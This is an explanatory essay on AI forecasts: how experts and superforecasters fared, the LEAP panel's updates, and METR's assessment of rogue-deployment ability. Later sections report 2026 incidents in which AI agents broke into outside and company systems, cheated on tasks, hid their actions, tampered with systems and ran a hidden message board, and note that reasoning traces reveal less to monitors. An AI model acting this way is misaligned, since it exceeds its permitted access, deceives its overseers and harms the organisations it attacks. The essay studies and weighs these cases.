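The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is only a modest reason to trust the experts more, because the rapid improvement of language models drove all four outcomes, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the four ratios, and someone who had trusted both groups equally about AI would now favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

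Domain experts also expected faster change than superforecasters in climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a factor of 60, and superforecasters overestimated it by a factor of 32.

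The two groups were almost equally accurate over all the questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

Forecasters' short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with their estimates of the various risks by the end of the century. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because 38 questions, only some of them about AI, can't distinguish good forecasters from average ones very clearly.

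The errors about AI matter because sceptics often start from how slowly the world changes. Superforecasters' record on AI is now poor, which also weakens a reason people give for trusting their low estimates of extinction. But given the missing correlation, having foreseen fast progress doesn't show that someone is right about extinction. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

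### What forecasters have expected since

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) shows how forecasters have changed their minds since then. Its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy answer monthly surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the panel forecast how much AI would have affected society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which more than halved the gap between them. However, about three-quarters of people stayed within a point of their earlier forecast, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

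In the same survey, experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. AI could manage 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts on every question. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

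A high score on the impact scale could mean great benefit or great harm. In the panel's next survey, which closed on June 10, 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. A forecaster who accepted both figures and thought the two cases equally likely would estimate 6%. Proof that progress was rapid would raise her estimate to 10%, even if she learned nothing about AI's goals.

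The panel also expected faster AI progress to bring greater benefits. In another survey, in June and July, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters expected life satisfaction to stay nearly flat either way.

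### A Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a tenth of the experts said 10% or less, while another tenth said 95% or more.

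The panel's question will almost certainly resolve as "no" for 2027. It depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose rules require that a solution has been published for at least two years and that mathematicians generally accept it. A solution published in 2026 can't qualify before 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40% for 2030. So the panel's low figures partly reflect the rules of the prize and aren't an exact measure of how capable it expected AI to become.

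The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many panellists with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of a solution each year is about 4%. Others thought the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" that current kinds of AI couldn't make. Those with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was perhaps a year and a half from solving one. It was later identified as the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mayland says this statement influenced his own forecast most, although he first had to decide how seriously to take it. The panel disagreed partly over precedent, much as the two groups in the eight-week study did.

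AI has improved quickly since the panel answered. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) notes that by August 2026 it could solve important open problems in mathematics and had nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. He had written a year earlier that it couldn't compete with them. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test. In another contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points a question in spring 2025, but only 0.26 in summer 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that the latest difference could easily be due to chance.

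These results favour people who expected fast progress, but those people aren't always the ones who worry about catastrophe. In the eight-week study, for example, the sceptics expected more of AI in mathematics than the worried forecasters did. Fast progress is evidence against sceptics who think AI will never become very capable, but much weaker evidence against Omar, the imaginary forecaster who relies on strong human defences, or against someone who expects capable AI to behave well.

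### How close are evaluators to finding dangerous capabilities?

Both groups in the eight-week study also said that one finding by evaluators would change their estimates of the risk. The question was whether, by the end of 2030, a group called ARC Evals or one with similar aims would conclude that leading AI models can do all of the following:

- devise effective strategies for copying themselves, in enough detail to carry out without direct human help
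- obtain the money, computing power or other resources they need
- avoid deactivation "in the wild", meaning outside a controlled environment.

The evaluators must see these abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them.

In February and March 2026, METR (formerly ARC Evals) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment.

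Starting such a deployment would require some of the planning and resources that the question describes. But METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* says that making one that could withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down appears "well beyond" the abilities evaluators have observed, so the answer is still no. According to Veiga, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 reached a similar conclusion, finding early signs of some relevant abilities but not at levels that could allow a loss of control.

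The condition about deactivation is open to interpretation. An AI might meet it by renting servers from several companies and starting a new copy whenever someone deletes an old one. A stricter reader might require the AI to survive a determined search by governments and cloud companies. METR's remark about a high-priority effort rules out the stricter version much more clearly than the looser one.

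METR made its assessment before the companies released their latest models, and four years remain until the deadline. The median sceptic gave this finding a 1% chance, which now looks too low. The concerned group's 25% looks more reasonable, though that group could also be wrong.

METR's early tests measured whether an AI could survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Success would mainly show ability, because an obedient AI might do all of this if the evaluators told it to. To learn about an AI's attitude toward people, we need to know what it does when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

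### Unwanted goals or poor engineering?

Several companies disclosed such behaviour in 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic reported in July that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) summarises the technical reports that OpenAI and two independent firms then published on that attack. OpenAI's agents had also broken into the company's own systems, worked together and sometimes tried to hide what they were doing, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). Some of the agents cheated on tasks unrelated to computer security.

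A concerned expert sees early signs of unwanted goals. Nobody asked these agents to attack outsiders or conceal their actions, and models from three different companies behaved similarly, so one company's mistake can't explain all of this behaviour. Gaining access to more systems is also the kind of step Omohundro expected an AI to take in pursuit of almost any goal. METR has catalogued 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both exceeding the task and deceiving someone.

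A sceptic sees agents that tried too hard to finish the tasks people had given them. Veiga reports that some observers noted that people had switched off guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The companies found and investigated the problems and told the public. METR thinks ordinary monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, because no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

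That last reassurance may not apply to later cases. METR began its catalogue for the assessment in February and March. In August, according to Insurance Journal, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tampered with the company's systems.

Trying too hard to finish a task is not very different from what most concerned experts fear. An AI at the port that gets around a safety check to move more containers is indifferent to the reason for the check, even if its only goal is to do its job. Sceptics and concerned experts could agree that this describes the 2026 agents, but they would still disagree about whether engineers can correct such behaviour before agents become much more capable.

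Knowing what agents do after a task ends would help distinguish excessive persistence from the pursuit of some further aim. An agent that breaks into a server to finish a test and then leaves was probably just too persistent. Persistence is a harder explanation to defend if the agent keeps its access for later or hides a copy of itself. Concealing its actions fits both explanations, since an agent might do so to avoid being interrupted or to protect an aim beyond the task.

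Counting incidents won't settle whether events have favoured either side. Of the 44 cases in METR's catalogue, 18 come from its own tests. METR found more than 100 instances of cheating and selected these 18 cases because they seemed especially interesting, so the catalogue doesn't show how often agents misbehave. Most of the other cases come from documents that companies chose to publish, and METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies kept private or failed to notice. Incident counts also depend on how many agents are running. If a company runs ten times as many agents as it did last year and reports three times as many incidents, reported incidents per agent have fallen by 70%.

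Better reporting of misalignment would help. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had run their own message board on a German wiki. OpenAI had considered the incident similar to misalignment it had already disclosed. In a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces, the company admitted that it and others "do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment. It promised a new framework, but some safety researchers doubted that a voluntary one would be enough.

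The eight-week study also asked whether developers would try to disable an AI that had cost at least $10 million after it sought power. Hacking on the AI's own initiative counted as power-seeking, so the Hugging Face attack seems to meet that condition. Whether OpenAI tried to "disable" the AI is less clear, because stopping a group of agents is different from withdrawing the model that runs them. Even a definite yes would hardly have changed the median sceptic's view, and an attack on a software company does little to show that AI could kill everyone.

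Future incidents may be harder to interpret. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. Fortune reports that OpenAI found this reasoning could reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour in its newer model, Astra. If companies report fewer incidents with such models, the models may be behaving better, or people may be catching less of what they do.
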